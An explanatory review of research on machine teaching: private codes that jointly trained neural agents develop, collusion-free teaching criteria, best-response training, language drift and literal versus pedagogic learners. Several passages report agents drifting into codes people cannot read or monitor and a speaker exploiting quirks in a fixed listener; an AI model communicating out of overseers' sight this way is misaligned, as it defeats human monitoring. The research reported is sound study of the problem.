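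### Protocols learned by more recent agents

Later researchers mostly agree with the 2017 result. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) reports that studies consistently find neural agents' codes often differ systematically from human language, for instance in compositionality and length. The review *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) attributes this to training for efficiency and warns that people cannot easily debug or monitor agents that use such codes.

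The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (Chauhan and Bera, 2026). In one of its simulated tasks, an aerial observer sees which of four sectors contains a goal, and a ground vehicle has to drive there. The observer can send one of four symbols at every decision. Chauhan and Bera trained 25 pairs from different random starts, then tested every observer with every other pair's vehicle, a total of 600 combinations. Vehicles reached the goal 98.0% of the time with the observer they had trained with and 14.4% of the time with another pair's observer.

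Renaming the four symbols did not fix the problem, so the 25 codes differed in more than their dictionaries. This sets them apart from the ten-picture codes above, where a dictionary can always translate one code into another. The best renaming Chauhan and Bera found closed about 17% of the gap, and they estimate with 95% confidence that at least 77% remains. Even a scrambled renaming, used as a control, closed about 9%. One likely reason renaming helped so little is that the symbols mixed information about the goal's sector with information about which way the vehicle should steer. Chauhan and Bera also tried letting the renaming vary with the stage of the journey, but most journeys ended before the later stages, which left too little data for a fair test.

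Joint training can also fail to produce a useful code. In another of their tasks, two robot arms move an object together, and only one of them knows the target. With a hand-designed four-symbol code, pairs succeeded 93.6% of the time. Pairs that invented their own four-symbol code succeeded 56.2% of the time, not significantly more than pairs that could not communicate (49.4%). When the receiving arm had already learned to follow the hand-designed code, pairs with a new sender succeeded 85.7% of the time. Part of that gain may come from the trained movements these pairs inherited and from their total training time, which was twice as long.

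A private code can be unreadable to people and still contain regularities that a program can find. In *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026), a classifier used the agents' symbols to predict which of several situations an agent was in. It was right 58% of the time, compared with 25% by chance and 100% for a code that people had designed. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) presents an algorithm that extracts rules of meaning from agents' messages, and notes that researchers have not yet extensively studied how to interpret such messages. According to *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), most studies check only whether the agents coordinate successfully, not whether they interpret the messages in the same way.

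Unlike the networks of 2017, language models have already learned from human text what things are and how they resemble each other. *From Signals to Structure* (2026) had such models play a signalling game, in which a sender points out one object among several using symbols with no fixed meaning. The resulting language links arbitrary signals to meanings that already have a structure. Both sides already divide up the world in similar ways, but they still have to agree on the signals. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework* cites work by Kouwenhoven and colleagues in which people and language models together could develop more human-like vocabularies than language models did among themselves.

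All of these experiments concern messages, most of them made of symbols that mean nothing at first. Teaching examples are different because they have a natural meaning, as a picture of a poodle does. But a network with random starting values has no access to that meaning, so the picture is just another signal to it.

### Teaching dimension and the coding trick

Learning theorists came across private codes while looking for the smallest number of examples a helpful teacher needs. To show how much a teacher can help, Zhu and colleagues describe a student who has to find a cut-off point between 0 and 1. Locating it to within 0.001 takes about 1,000 random examples, about ten if the student can choose which points to ask about, and only two if a teacher chooses them.

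In this theory, an example is an object with a truthful label, "yes" if it belongs to the concept and "no" if it doesn't. The *teaching dimension* of a concept is the smallest number of examples needed to rule out every other concept under consideration. The teaching dimension of a class of concepts is the largest teaching dimension of any concept in the class.

This measure ignores any help the student could get from knowing that the teacher is cooperative. *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* (Zilles, Lange and colleagues, 2011) gives a case that works like a row of 100 switches, of which at most one is broken. The teacher can convey that switch 7 is broken by showing just that switch, but has to show all 100 to convey that none is broken, because any switch left out could be the broken one. A student who trusts the teacher, however, could conclude that none is broken after seeing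 a single working switch, since the teacher would otherwise have shown the broken one.

Their second case concerns objects with four yes-or-no features and rules such as "the first feature is absent and the second present". Suppose the teacher shows two objects that fit the rule, one with features no-yes-no-no and the other no-yes-yes-yes. Most people would probably guess that only the first two features matter, because a helpful teacher would not have kept them the same without a reason. Every rule of this kind can be taught this way with only two examples, whereas the teaching dimension of the class is 16.

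Once a theory allows the student to draw conclusions from the teacher's choices, however, the two can cheat by numbering all the concepts and objects in advance. The teacher then conveys each concept by showing the object with the same number. If "dog" is the seventh concept and a giraffe the seventh object, the teacher shows a giraffe with the truthful label "no", and the student looks up the seventh concept. One example is enough to teach any concept this way, whatever the example shows, as long as there are at least as many objects as concepts. Zilles and colleagues point out that such an agreement may be impossible in practice, for instance when a human teacher represents the concepts differently from the machine. But two networks trained together can develop such a code without explicitly agreeing on it.

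### The Goldman and Mathias criterion

The most widely used way to exclude such tricks goes back to Goldman and Mathias (1993), in *Teaching a Smarter Learner*, whose journal version followed in 1996. It has two parts:

- The teacher's examples must be consistent with the concept.
- If someone adds further truthful examples of the same concept, the student must still give the same answer.

Imagine that a third person adds examples to the lesson, all of which support the right answer. A student who relies on what the examples show has no reason to change its answer, but one who relies on a numbered list does. Suppose the eighth concept is "canines" and the eighth object is a hippo, again with the label "no". A student who sees both the giraffe and the hippo would have to answer "dog", because the hippo is an additional truthful example for "dog". It would also have to answer "canines", because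 the giraffe is an additional truthful example for "canines". It can't do both, so this teacher and student fail the criterion.

Joint training, as Milli and colleagues describe it, does not require the teacher's examples to belong to the concept being taught, so the teacher can use a giraffe to teach "dog". It also does not penalise a student for changing its answer after seeing an extra picture of a poodle.

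### No-clash teaching

In *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (2019), Kirkpatrick and colleagues used a model called no-clash teaching to find how few examples a teacher can use without breaking the criterion. Two concepts *clash* if each fits the examples the teacher would use for the other, and the model allows no clashes.

A small class shows how this works. Fallat, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2022), in *On Batch Teaching Without Collusion*, use four objects in a ring, and the concepts are the four pairs of neighbours. The seasons can stand in for the objects. The teaching dimension is 2, because "spring belongs" fits both winter–spring and spring–summer. But a no-clash teacher needs only one example for each pair:

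| Pair of seasons | First-season code | Last-season code |
|---|---|---|
| Winter–spring | Winter: yes | Spring: yes |
| Spring–summer | Spring: yes | Summer: yes |
| Summer–autumn | Summer: yes | Autumn: yes |
| Autumn–winter | Autumn: yes | Winter: yes |

No two pairs clash in the first-season code. The example for winter–spring is winter, and the example for spring–summer is spring. Only winter–spring fits both examples, because spring–summer doesn't contain winter. The same holds for any other two neighbouring pairs. Opposite pairs, such as winter–spring and summer–autumn, share no season, so neither fits both examples.

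For contrast, suppose the teacher conveyed winter–spring with "spring: yes" and spring–summer with "autumn: no". The two examples are different, so a student could learn to tell them apart. But both pairs contain spring and neither contains autumn, so the concepts clash. Of the 136 codes that give each pair of seasons a different single example, 32 avoid clashes.

Fallat and colleagues prove that avoiding clashes is equivalent to meeting the criterion. If two concepts clash, their combined examples truthfully extend the lesson for each, so the student would have to give both answers at once. If no concepts clash, the student can answer with a concept that fits everything it has seen and whose own teaching examples are among the things it has seen. At most one concept meets both conditions, so further truthful examples can't change the answer. Therefore, no method that respects the criterion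 can use fewer examples in the worst case than the best no-clash teacher.

No-clash teaching can require far fewer examples than teaching by elimination. Simon (2022), in *Tournaments, Johnson Graphs, and NC-Teaching*, considers a tournament in which every player meets every other player once. Each player has a list made up of that player and everyone they beat. A no-clash teacher can convey any list with one example, the player it belongs to. But if the results are random, that player appears on about half of all the lists, so the example rules out only about half of the alternatives. Simon proves that for some tournaments, the number of examples needed to single out any list by elimination grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of players.

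Khazaliya and Kuske (2026) state in *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* that one example per concept is enough for every class of up to five concepts. They list as an open question whether no-clash teaching ever needs more examples than the VC dimension, a standard measure of how hard a class is to learn from random examples.

### Other ways to rule out tricks

Theorists have proposed several other restrictions, and they have not agreed on one definition of a coding trick.

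- *Order independence* comes from Zilles and colleagues. If someone renumbers the concepts or the objects, or swaps "yes" and "no" for one of the objects, the teaching must stay the same apart from these changes. This excludes numbered lists directly.
- *Incompatible hypothesis spaces*, a proposal by Angluin and Kriķis from 1997, means that the teacher and student describe the possible concepts in different ways, so they can't easily share a list.
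- *Hyperrobust learning*, which Ott and Stephan proposed in 2002, requires the student to learn not only the original concepts but also all the concepts that a certain family of transformations turns them into.
- For lessons in which the order of examples matters, Mansouri, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching*, require that a student with a single favourite answer keep it as long as later examples fit.

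These definitions exclude different codes. The first-season code passes the Goldman and Mathias criterion but fails order independence. Swapping winter with spring and summer with autumn leaves the set of four season pairs unchanged, and the winter–spring pair still contains the same two seasons. An order-independent teacher would therefore have to treat winter and spring alike when teaching that pair, but the first-season code singles out winter.

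### Collusion-free teaching can still be unreadable

A student who hears only that winter is in the pair can't tell whether the answer is winter–spring or autumn–winter. The first-season and last-season codes are both free of collusion under the Goldman and Mathias criterion, but if the teacher uses one and the student uses the other, every answer is wrong. Fallat and colleagues argue that settling on one code is a kind of collusion that the criterion allows.

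Another class that they discuss leads to a stranger code. Suppose that a café may or may not serve tea, and may or may not serve coffee. The teacher can convey the whole menu with one truthful statement:

| Menu | Statement |
|---|---|
| Neither | It doesn't serve tea |
| Tea only | It doesn't serve coffee |
| Coffee only | It serves coffee |
| Both | It serves tea |

No two menus clash. If someone adds the missing fact, the student still gives the right answer, so this code passes the criterion. But it would look arbitrary to most people, who have no reason to conclude from "it serves tea" that the café also serves coffee, or from "it serves coffee" that it doesn't serve tea. The only other one-statement code that passes is the same one with tea and coffee swapped, so a teacher who wants to save a statement here has no natural code to choose. Fallat and colleagues show that a no-clash teacher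 also saves statements on longer menus, needing only half as many as there are drinks, rounded up.

They therefore propose a stricter condition. The teacher must also choose examples that fit the concepts under only one assignment. This rules out the café code and both season codes. The teacher then needs two examples in each of these classes, and can name both drinks or both seasons.

But even the stricter condition doesn't guarantee readable teaching. Take the three meanings "Dalmatians", "dogs" and "animals", and three objects to teach them with, a Dalmatian, a poodle and a giraffe. Both of the following codes satisfy it:

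| Meaning | Code for a student who prefers narrow meanings | Code for a student who prefers broad meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Dalmatians | Dalmatian: yes | Poodle: no |
| Dogs | Poodle: yes | Giraffe: no |
| Animals | Giraffe: yes | Dalmatian: yes |

A student who prefers broad meanings assumes a new word covers as much as the examples allow, so a single Dalmatian is enough to teach "animals". People tend to favour the narrower meanings that fit, so they would probably misread this example badly. The conditions against collusion don't restrict which meanings the student prefers, and in this class that preference determines whether people can follow the teaching.

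Conversely, a code can be easy to follow and still fail the Goldman and Mathias criterion. Zilles and colleagues describe a class that works like three tests of increasing difficulty, where anyone who passes a test also passes the easier ones. The teacher reports "passed the easy test" to mean that the pupil passed only that test, and "failed the hard test" to mean that the pupil passed the other two. Most listeners would probably understand both reports, because they would assume the teacher would otherwise have mentioned a pass on a harder test or a failure on an easier one. The code fails the criterion because both results fit both reports, so a listener who hears both reports cannot tell whether the pupil passed the medium test.

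## Training the student first and then holding it fixed

The conditions against collusion don't determine how the student interprets examples. Milli and colleagues first trained the student to interpret examples in a way people can understand, and only then trained the teacher. They called this *best-response training* because the teacher learns the best response to a fixed student.

### The two steps

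1. The student learns alone. For each randomly drawn concept, it sees a few random members, such as points scattered inside a rectangle, and guesses the concept. Gradient descent adjusts the student until its error stops falling.
2. The researchers then freeze the student's adjustable numbers. Lessons run as they do in joint training, but gradient descent now adjusts only the teacher.

The invented case with a dog picture and a cat picture shows why this helps. In that case, p was the probability that the teacher shows the matching picture, and q was the probability that the student takes a picture at face value. In step 1, every picture matches its concept, so the student's success rate is q. Training raises q from any starting value, including the 0.4 that led joint training to the reversed code. In step 2, raising p improves the success rate as long as q is above 1/2, so the teacher would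 learn the natural code even if the student had only reached 0.6.

In step 2, the teacher can use examples that don't belong to the concept. In the rectangle task, it can put a point anywhere on the plane. But the student was trained only on points inside rectangles, so it guesses rectangles that contain every point it is given. A point outside the correct rectangle would make the student's guess too large, so the teacher learns to choose points inside it. Of these, opposite corners are the most informative.

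### One round of the human model

Milli and colleagues based the two steps on Shafto and colleagues' model of teaching, in which teacher and student repeatedly work out how to respond to each other. The random examples in step 1 correspond to the model's starting point, strong sampling. A student trained on them is a literal learner. In step 2, the teacher works out what to show such a learner, which completes the first round. The student would become a pedagogic learner in the next round, but it never reaches it.

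The match is looser in the details, because the model's student has a degree of belief in every concept, whereas most of the student networks output a single guess. Training on squared error teaches a network to output the average of the possible concepts, weighted by how likely each one is. When a concept is a list of ones and zeros, as in the task with object properties, this average still expresses belief. For example, an output of 0.8 for "red" means roughly an 80% chance that the concept requires red.

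The teacher network also differs from the teacher in Shafto and colleagues' model. They set α to 1, so their teacher often shows second-best examples. Gradient descent pushes the teacher network towards whichever examples give the lowest error, which corresponds to a very large α. In the earlier six-interval example, a teacher with a very large α would show the endpoints almost every time after a single round.

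Milli and colleagues report in a footnote that additional best responses, in which student and teacher take further turns adapting to each other, did not make the teaching more interpretable. This is probably because the teacher already gives nearly the best examples after one round, which leaves little room for improvement.

### The four tasks

In each task, the team compared examples from the best-response teacher, examples from a jointly trained teacher and random draws from the concept. Each teacher used two examples to convey a concept.

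| Task | Student's training in step 1 | Natural strategy | Best-response teacher | Random examples | Jointly trained teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 10 random points | Two opposite corners | Close to the corners | Further away | Further away |
| Two-peaked distributions | 5 random lines | One line at each peak | Close to the peaks | Further away | Further away |
| Object properties | 5 random images | Two images that share only the required properties | 87% match | 36% match | 0% match |
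| Image hierarchies | 5 random images | Two images whose narrowest shared category is the concept | 100% match | Better than joint training | At most 20% match |

In the rectangle task, the edges lie between −10 and 10, and the error is the sum of squared differences. To score the teacher, the researchers matched its two points to opposite corners and added the two distances, using the match with the smallest total. For a rectangle with corners at (0, 0) and (6, 4), the points (1, 1) and (6, 4) would score about 1.4. Students from both kinds of training could work out the rectangle from two points, so joint training failed only on readability.

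The corner strategy may depend on the number of points in step 1. Ten random points leave an average gap of 1/11 of the rectangle's width between the outermost point and each side. If a student learns to correct for this gap and applies the same correction to two points, the teacher's best points are about 9% of the width in from the sides, which still looks like a choice of corners. Two random points leave an average gap of a third of the width on each side, so if the student trained on pairs, the teacher's best points would be a third of the way in. On this rough calculation, ordinary examples and a fixed student would not be enough to produce the corner strategy.

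A reviewer who blogged about the paper in 2018 was impressed by the results overall but wondered whether the researchers had needed to tune such numbers by hand. The reviewer also noted that the paper does not specify the networks' architecture.

**Two-peaked distributions.** Each concept is a set of lines whose lengths cluster around two values between 0 and 20. A random example is equally likely to come from either cluster, and its length typically differs from that cluster's peak by about 1. The student guesses the two peaks, and the error is again the sum of squared differences. Half the time, two random lines come from the same cluster and give no information about the other. The best-response teacher more consistently showed one line from each cluster.

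**Object properties.** Each image shows an object that is small, medium or large, is red, blue or green, is a square or a circle, and may have a border. A concept requires one to three of these properties, such as "red" or "red circle". The student outputs ten numbers, one for each property value, and the error is the squared difference between these numbers and the correct values, which are ones and zeros. In both kinds of training, the student started with three-property concepts, then moved on to two and then one. The teacher had to pick from a fixed set of images, so the team used Gumbel-Softmax, which lets gradient descent adjust such a choice gradually.

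To teach "red", the best-response teacher showed a large red square without a border and then a small red circle with one. They have only their colour in common. Random examples can easily mislead a student. For instance, a large red square and a small red circle, both with borders, fit "red", "has a border" and "red with a border". If the three concepts were equally likely beforehand, a literal learner would give "red with a border" a probability of about 73% and "red" only 18%, because a random draw from the narrower concept is more likely to produce this pair.

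If concepts with one, two and three required properties are equally common, two random members of a concept match the natural strategy 36% of the time, exactly the figure that Milli and colleagues measured. The rate is 57% for three-property concepts, which leave only one other property to vary, and 19% for one-property concepts. But a jointly trained teacher can also pick images that don't belong to the concept, and two images drawn at random from all 36 combinations of properties would match the natural strategy only about 1.5% of the time. The 0% for joint training is therefore about what we would expect from a code unrelated to the concept, and isn't evidence that the networks avoided the natural strategy.

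**Image hierarchies.** The concepts are categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs arranged in a tree. The team used the branches for apes (16 concepts), parrots (19) and felines (57). The teacher can show only photographs from the most specific categories. To convey "ape", it can show an orangutan and a siamang, since a siamang and a gibbon would convey only "lesser ape". The student assigns a probability to each category, and the error (cross-entropy) rises as the probability of the correct category falls.

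In this task, an existing image-recognition network first converted each photograph into 2,048 numbers that describe its content, so the networks did not have to interpret raw pixels. Even so, the jointly trained teacher's examples matched the natural strategy less often than random examples did. Good information about the photographs was not enough for joint training to produce a teacher whose choices people could interpret.

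### Two tests on people

Milli and colleagues recruited people online to learn from the best-response teacher in two of the tasks.

In the two-peaked task, 60 people learned ten concepts from two lines each. Half saw the teacher's lines and half saw random ones. They then rated how likely each of five test lines was to belong to the concept, on a scale from 1 to 5. An answer counted as correct only if the person rated both lines at the peaks above 3 and the other three lines at 3 or below. Someone rating at random would meet this standard about 3% of the time.

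People averaged 18% correct with the teacher's lines and 8% with random ones, but individual scores differed widely. The best person in the teacher group got 70% right, against 20% for the best in the random group, and scores varied about three times as much in the teacher group.

The tendency to assume a single cluster can't fully explain the low scores. In four of the ten concepts, no test line fell between the two peaks, so someone who assumed a single cluster could still have got those four right.

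In the property task, 80 people learned ten concepts, half with one required property and half with two. They saw two images per concept and then decided whether each of four new images belonged. People who saw the teacher's examples were right 76% of the time, compared with 71% for people who saw random examples and 50% for guessing. Each person classified 40 images, so those who saw the teacher's examples got about two more right, 30 instead of 28.

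The researchers describe the difference as highly significant (p < 0.001), but the statistical model they used normally treats answers as independent. Since each person gave 40 answers, the evidence is probably somewhat weaker than that figure implies.

The gain is small compared with the teacher's advantage on the other measure of interpretability. For concepts with one or two properties, random pairs follow the natural strategy only about a quarter of the time. The gain may be small partly because people can still learn a good deal from ambiguous examples. A person who wrongly concludes that the concept is "red with a border" will still classify every object correctly except red ones without a border. People also tended to give colour too much weight, whichever examples they saw.

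Both tests compared the teacher's chosen examples with random members of the concept, which are already readable. The teacher's choices helped people slightly in one task and improved on a very low baseline in the other. The only evidence that best-response teaching is more readable than jointly trained teaching is the comparison with natural strategies.

### Two changes at once

The experiment was meant to imitate only the inability to optimise jointly, but best-response training differs from joint training in two ways. The student no longer adapts to the teacher, and it learns to interpret examples by training on ordinary members of the concept. Either change might explain the readable teaching, or both might be needed.

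| When the student sees ordinary examples | Student adapts along with the teacher | Student is fixed while the teacher learns |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Private codes | Not tested |
| Only before the teacher learns | No more interpretable than joint training throughout | Close to the natural strategies |
| Before and while the teacher learns | Not tested | Makes no difference, since the student no longer learns |

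The middle row comes closest to isolating the effect of fixing the student, because the student first learns from ordinary examples in both cells. The left-hand result comes from the same footnote as the result on additional best responses, and Milli and colleagues give no figures for it.

The result is also slightly surprising, because in the case with two animals it would be enough for the student to learn from ordinary examples first. A student that starts near q = 1 draws the teacher to the natural code even if both then adapt. In richer tasks, the teacher and student have more ways to drift. For example, the code for rectangles in which every point is shifted to the right could develop in many small steps without ever increasing the error much.

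Holding the student fixed preserves its existing way of interpreting examples, whether good or bad. In the 2017 experiment, this may have helped simply by preventing the student from losing a natural way of interpreting them.

An experiment in the bottom-left cell would test this, with teacher and student adapting to each other while the student keeps seeing ordinary examples between lessons. If the teaching stayed readable, separate training would be only one of several ways to keep the student interpreting examples in the usual way. If the pair still developed a private code, joint training would be harmful even for a student that regularly sees ordinary examples. People are arguably in this cell, since they adapt to their teachers but also keep seeing ordinary dogs.

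### Later comparisons

The closest later comparisons concern image descriptions, not teaching examples. They support the footnote's result that the effect of early training on natural material fades. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes how dialogue agents trained on human text slowly lose its grammar and meanings once training rewards only task success.

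In *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) tested a setup similar to the bottom-left cell. A speaker network describes a photograph, and a listener network picks it out from ten. They measured how well the listener understood English captions written by people. Training on captions first and then only playing the game jointly gave much worse results than continuing to alternate between the two. Joint play usually made the listener worse at understanding captions, but the next round of caption training more than reversed this. Freezing the speaker during joint play improved results slightly more. The test measures only whether the student's reading stays natural, which is half of what readable teaching requires. Lowe and colleagues also caution that the ranking of the methods may not hold elsewhere.

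Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) compared joint training and training with a fixed partner in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*. They trained speakers to describe one of two cartoon scenes so that a listener could tell which was meant. Some speakers learned alongside the listener, while others learned with a fixed listener that had been trained on human captions. The table shows how often people picked the right scene from the speakers' descriptions.

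| How the speaker uses human captions | Trained with a joint listener | Trained with a fixed listener |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 50% (guessing) | Not tested |
| Learns from them first, with a penalty for drifting away | 69% | 75% |
| Learns from them while playing the game | 71% | 68% |
| Chooses among captions from a frozen captioning network | 81% | 86% |
| The same, with its own model of the listener | 86% | 87% |

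The listener trained with the caption-free speaker understood it 98% of the time, so the pair had a nearly perfect private code. Speakers with some tie to human captions did far better with people, even when the listener adapted too. Fixing the listener changed the results by −3 to +6 points, and some of that could be chance because each figure for joint listeners is based on 400 answers. In this game, the tie to natural language mattered much more than separate training. The comparison doesn't settle the 2017 question, because Lazaridou and colleagues tied the speaker to natural material, whereas Milli and colleagues tied only the student and left the teacher free.

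Joint training made messages harder for people to interpret even when every message was natural. In a further experiment, Lazaridou and colleagues let the speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target scene. As the researchers trained more parts of the two networks jointly, the listener's accuracy rose from 88% to 96%, while people's fell from 92% to 88%. In one game the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. The listener still picked the right scene, presumably because the sentence had acquired an extra meaning during joint training.

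A fixed student with natural training doesn't guarantee readable messages either. According to *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025), a fixed listener largely prevents drift because it anchors communication to the original training data, but a speaker can still exploit quirks in the listener's behaviour. Wang, White and colleagues (2021) found a clear case of this in *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*. They trained listeners on correct descriptions of coloured shapes, fixed one listener, and trained a speaker to help it pick one of three images.

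With a vocabulary of 15 words and symbols, all taken from those descriptions, the speaker succeeded in 90% of new games with its own listener and 80% with a different one. With a vocabulary of about 51,000, it succeeded in 94% with its own listener but only 36% with a different one, where guessing would succeed in 33%. Only 1% of the words and word fragments it used from this larger vocabulary came from the original descriptions. The listener had never learned what the rest meant but still responded to them confidently, and the speaker found the responses that happened to be useful.

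This setup is the same as best-response training, but it had the opposite result, probably because natural training had covered only a tiny part of what the speaker could say. In the image tasks, Milli and colleagues' teacher could choose only from a fixed set of ordinary pictures, which left far less room for such tricks.

Teaching can also stay readable when both sides keep changing. *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* (Vaduguru, Fried and Pu, 2023) studies teaching by example, using regular expressions, which are patterns that match some strings of characters and not others. A student network first learned from randomly generated examples. Then, in each round, a teacher network proposed truthful examples, the student proposed rival patterns that fitted them, and a calculation based on a model of human communication picked the example that best singled out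 the right pattern. Both networks then trained on the chosen examples.

Eleven people taught patterns to the resulting student, giving up to ten examples for each. The student found the right pattern 23 percentage points more often than one trained only on random examples, and about as often as one trained on examples written by people. So repeated adaptation need not lead to a private code. But the networks took turns, and the examples had to be true and were selected by an explicit rule, so the experiment doesn't show which of these safeguards mattered. The experiment also measured how well the network learned from people, whereas the 2017 tests measured how well people learned from the network.

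*A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* (Ardywibowo, Dalal and Jiao, 2026) returns to joint training for a different purpose, training a single language model as both teacher and student. As teacher, the model receives extra help, such as a verified solution. Training rewards it for solving the task and penalises it for straying from what the student would write. On a set of mathematics problems, the method reached the same accuracy as a standard form of reinforcement learning while generating one-thirteenth as much text. The study did not measure whether people could follow the teaching. The penalty keeps the teacher close to the student, but it would not stop the two from drifting away from human usage together.

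## Teaching a partner whose reasoning is only partly known

Human teachers never know exactly how their students will interpret an example. Milli and colleagues suggested that this uncertainty might help explain why human teaching is readable, but they did not test the idea.

A teacher who only partly knows how a student reasons can be expected to choose more natural examples, partly because the teacher can't use a private code without knowing it. Suppose a teacher has ten pictures for ten concepts. Of the possible students, 20% read pictures naturally, and each of the others has a different random code. A teacher who knows the student's code always succeeds, but one who doesn't know which student is present does best with the natural picture, which works for 28% of students (the natural readers plus a tenth of the others), compared with 8% for any other picture.

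If every student had a random code, each picture would work for 10% of them, and the teacher would have no reason to prefer the natural one. So not knowing a student's code gives the teacher a reason to choose readable examples only if the natural reading is already the most common among students.

### Literal and pedagogic partners

Students can be unsure about their teachers too. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied a robot that watches a person act and infers what the person wants. The person is the teacher and the robot is the learner, but the robot may not know whether the person is trying to teach. Milli and Dragan describe a ladder of assumptions:

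1. A *literal teacher* simply does the task as well as possible.
2. A *literal learner* assumes that the teacher is literal.
3. A *pedagogic teacher* acts in a way that would inform a literal learner.
4. A *pedagogic learner* assumes that the teacher is pedagogic.

More levels of reasoning could be added, starting with a teacher who acts to inform a pedagogic learner. The levels alternate between teacher and learner, as in Shafto and colleagues' model of teaching, but stop after two for each partner.

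In Milli and Dragan's example, a robot knows that people may walk on the pavement but not whether they may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show the robot that it is allowed. Suppose that both keep to the pavement if the grass is off limits, and that the robot initially thinks the grass is equally likely to be allowed or off limits.

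A robot that sees someone walking on the grass can infer that this is allowed. If it sees someone on the pavement, its conclusion depends on what it assumes about the person. A literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, assigns probability 2/3 to the grass being off limits, because a literal person is twice as likely to take the pavement when the grass is off limits as when it is allowed. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, concludes with certainty that the grass is off limits, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed.

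To compare the four pairings, we can score the robot by the square of the probability it gives to the wrong answer:

| Person | Robot | Error if the grass is fine | Error if it is off limits | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |

In the second and fourth rows, the robot makes a wrong assumption about the person. The literal robot infers too little from the pedagogic person's behaviour, while the pedagogic robot infers too much from the literal person's behaviour and is sometimes certain of something false.

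### The theorem

Milli and Dragan prove that these pairings come in the same order, though possibly with ties, in every game where teacher and learner share one payoff. Write T₀ and T₁ for the literal and pedagogic teacher, L₀ and L₁ for the literal and pedagogic learner, and U for the payoff. Then

U(T₁, L₁) ≥ U(T₁, L₀) ≥ U(T₀, L₀) ≥ U(T₀, L₁).

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

1. L₁ is the best response to T₁, so L₀ can't do better than L₁ with that teacher.
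2. T₁ does at least as well with L₀ as T₀ does, because the definition of the pedagogic teacher requires it.
3. L₀ is the best response to T₀, so L₁ can't do better than L₀ with that teacher.

A literal learner with a pedagogic teacher therefore does at least as well as a pedagogic learner with a literal teacher. The same argument holds for any two adjacent levels higher in the hierarchy.

The theorem requires the teacher only to improve on literal behaviour, not to find the best demonstration. The learner must meet a stricter condition and give the best possible response for the payoff in question. Suppose the payoff in the grass example were the average probability that the robot gives to the truth. With a literal person, the literal robot would then score 2/3 and the pedagogic robot 3/4, which reverses the last two rows of the table. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the best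 response under that payoff is to put all belief on the likelier answer, which the literal robot doesn't do.

The theorem also does not imply that a learner should always be literal. In the grass example, a literal robot is guaranteed an average error of at most 0.17, compared with 0.25 for a pedagogic robot. But if more than 60% of the people the robot meets are pedagogic, the pedagogic robot makes smaller errors on average. A learner with a good idea of how common teaching is may therefore do well to assume that people are teaching.

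The theorem also has no direct bearing on whether people can follow the teaching. That depends on the starting point, as it does with Shafto and colleagues' equations, and the starting point could be a private code. Uncertainty about the partner is a reason to stay near the bottom of the ladder, but this makes the teaching easier to follow only if people can understand the examples chosen at the bottom rung.

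### Showing a task and doing it

*Showing versus Doing* provides evidence that people act differently when they teach. In its example, someone cooking a chicken for dinner does it efficiently, while someone teaching a beginner may make a point of washing their hands after touching the raw meat, so that the beginner learns to keep it away from other food.

In their first experiment, 60 people moved across a grid to one of three goals. Some only had to reach the goal, while others had to show a partner where it was and earned a bonus based on how well the partner did. To reach a goal up and to the right, a person could go right first, but those steps would also fit a goal in the lower right corner. Going up first avoids this confusion. People who had to show a partner the goal chose the clearer route more often, with an average score of 1.82 out of 3 compared with 1.05 for the others, even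 though reaching the goal would have revealed it anyway.

In the second experiment, also with 60 people, there was more to teach. The grid contained orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe or lost the person two points when stepped on, giving eight possible combinations. People who were simply doing the task knew the combination and collected points by walking to the goal. Those who were showing it collected points in the same way, but they also expected another person to watch their path and apply the lesson on a new grid, which would add to the demonstrator's bonus.

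Those who were showing visited a greater variety of safe tiles and stayed on coloured tiles even when plain white ones were available. They also looped back to earlier tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the other group. Looping over purple tiles wastes effort for someone who only wants to reach the goal, but it clearly signals that purple is safe. The two groups won about the same number of points.

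The researchers then gave the paths to a standard algorithm for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what a person finds rewarding from their behaviour. The algorithm worked out the tile values more accurately from showing than from doing. It is a literal learner because it assumes that the person is just doing the task, and the result agrees with the middle inequality in the theorem.

### When pedagogic learners met real people

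Milli and Dragan used the paths from the tile experiment to compare literal and pedagogic learners. Each computer learner took a person's path as input and picked the most probable of the eight combinations.

The literal learner expected people to choose moves that led to more points, with some random error. The pedagogic learner expected them to value teaching as well. In its model, each move earns

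points + κ × (the rise in a literal learner's belief in the true combination),

where κ (kappa) sets how much the person cares about teaching. The model had a good record. Milli and Dragan took its settings from earlier work by Ho and colleagues, who had chosen them to match people's actual demonstrations.

As the theorem implies, the pedagogic learner did significantly worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal learner did with people who were teaching. The literal learner also did slightly better than the pedagogic learner when people were trying to teach. That difference was not statistically significant, but according to the theorem the pedagogic learner should do at least as well. When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model, the pedagogic learner did better, so the problem was that people did not teach as the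 model assumed.

Milli and Dragan's explanation is that people vary in how pedagogic they are. While 89.7% of the people who were only doing the task behaved more like the literal model, 70.0% of those trying to teach behaved more like the pedagogic model. Milli and Dragan then simulated a group in which 70% of the teachers were pedagogic. The pedagogic learner's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed.

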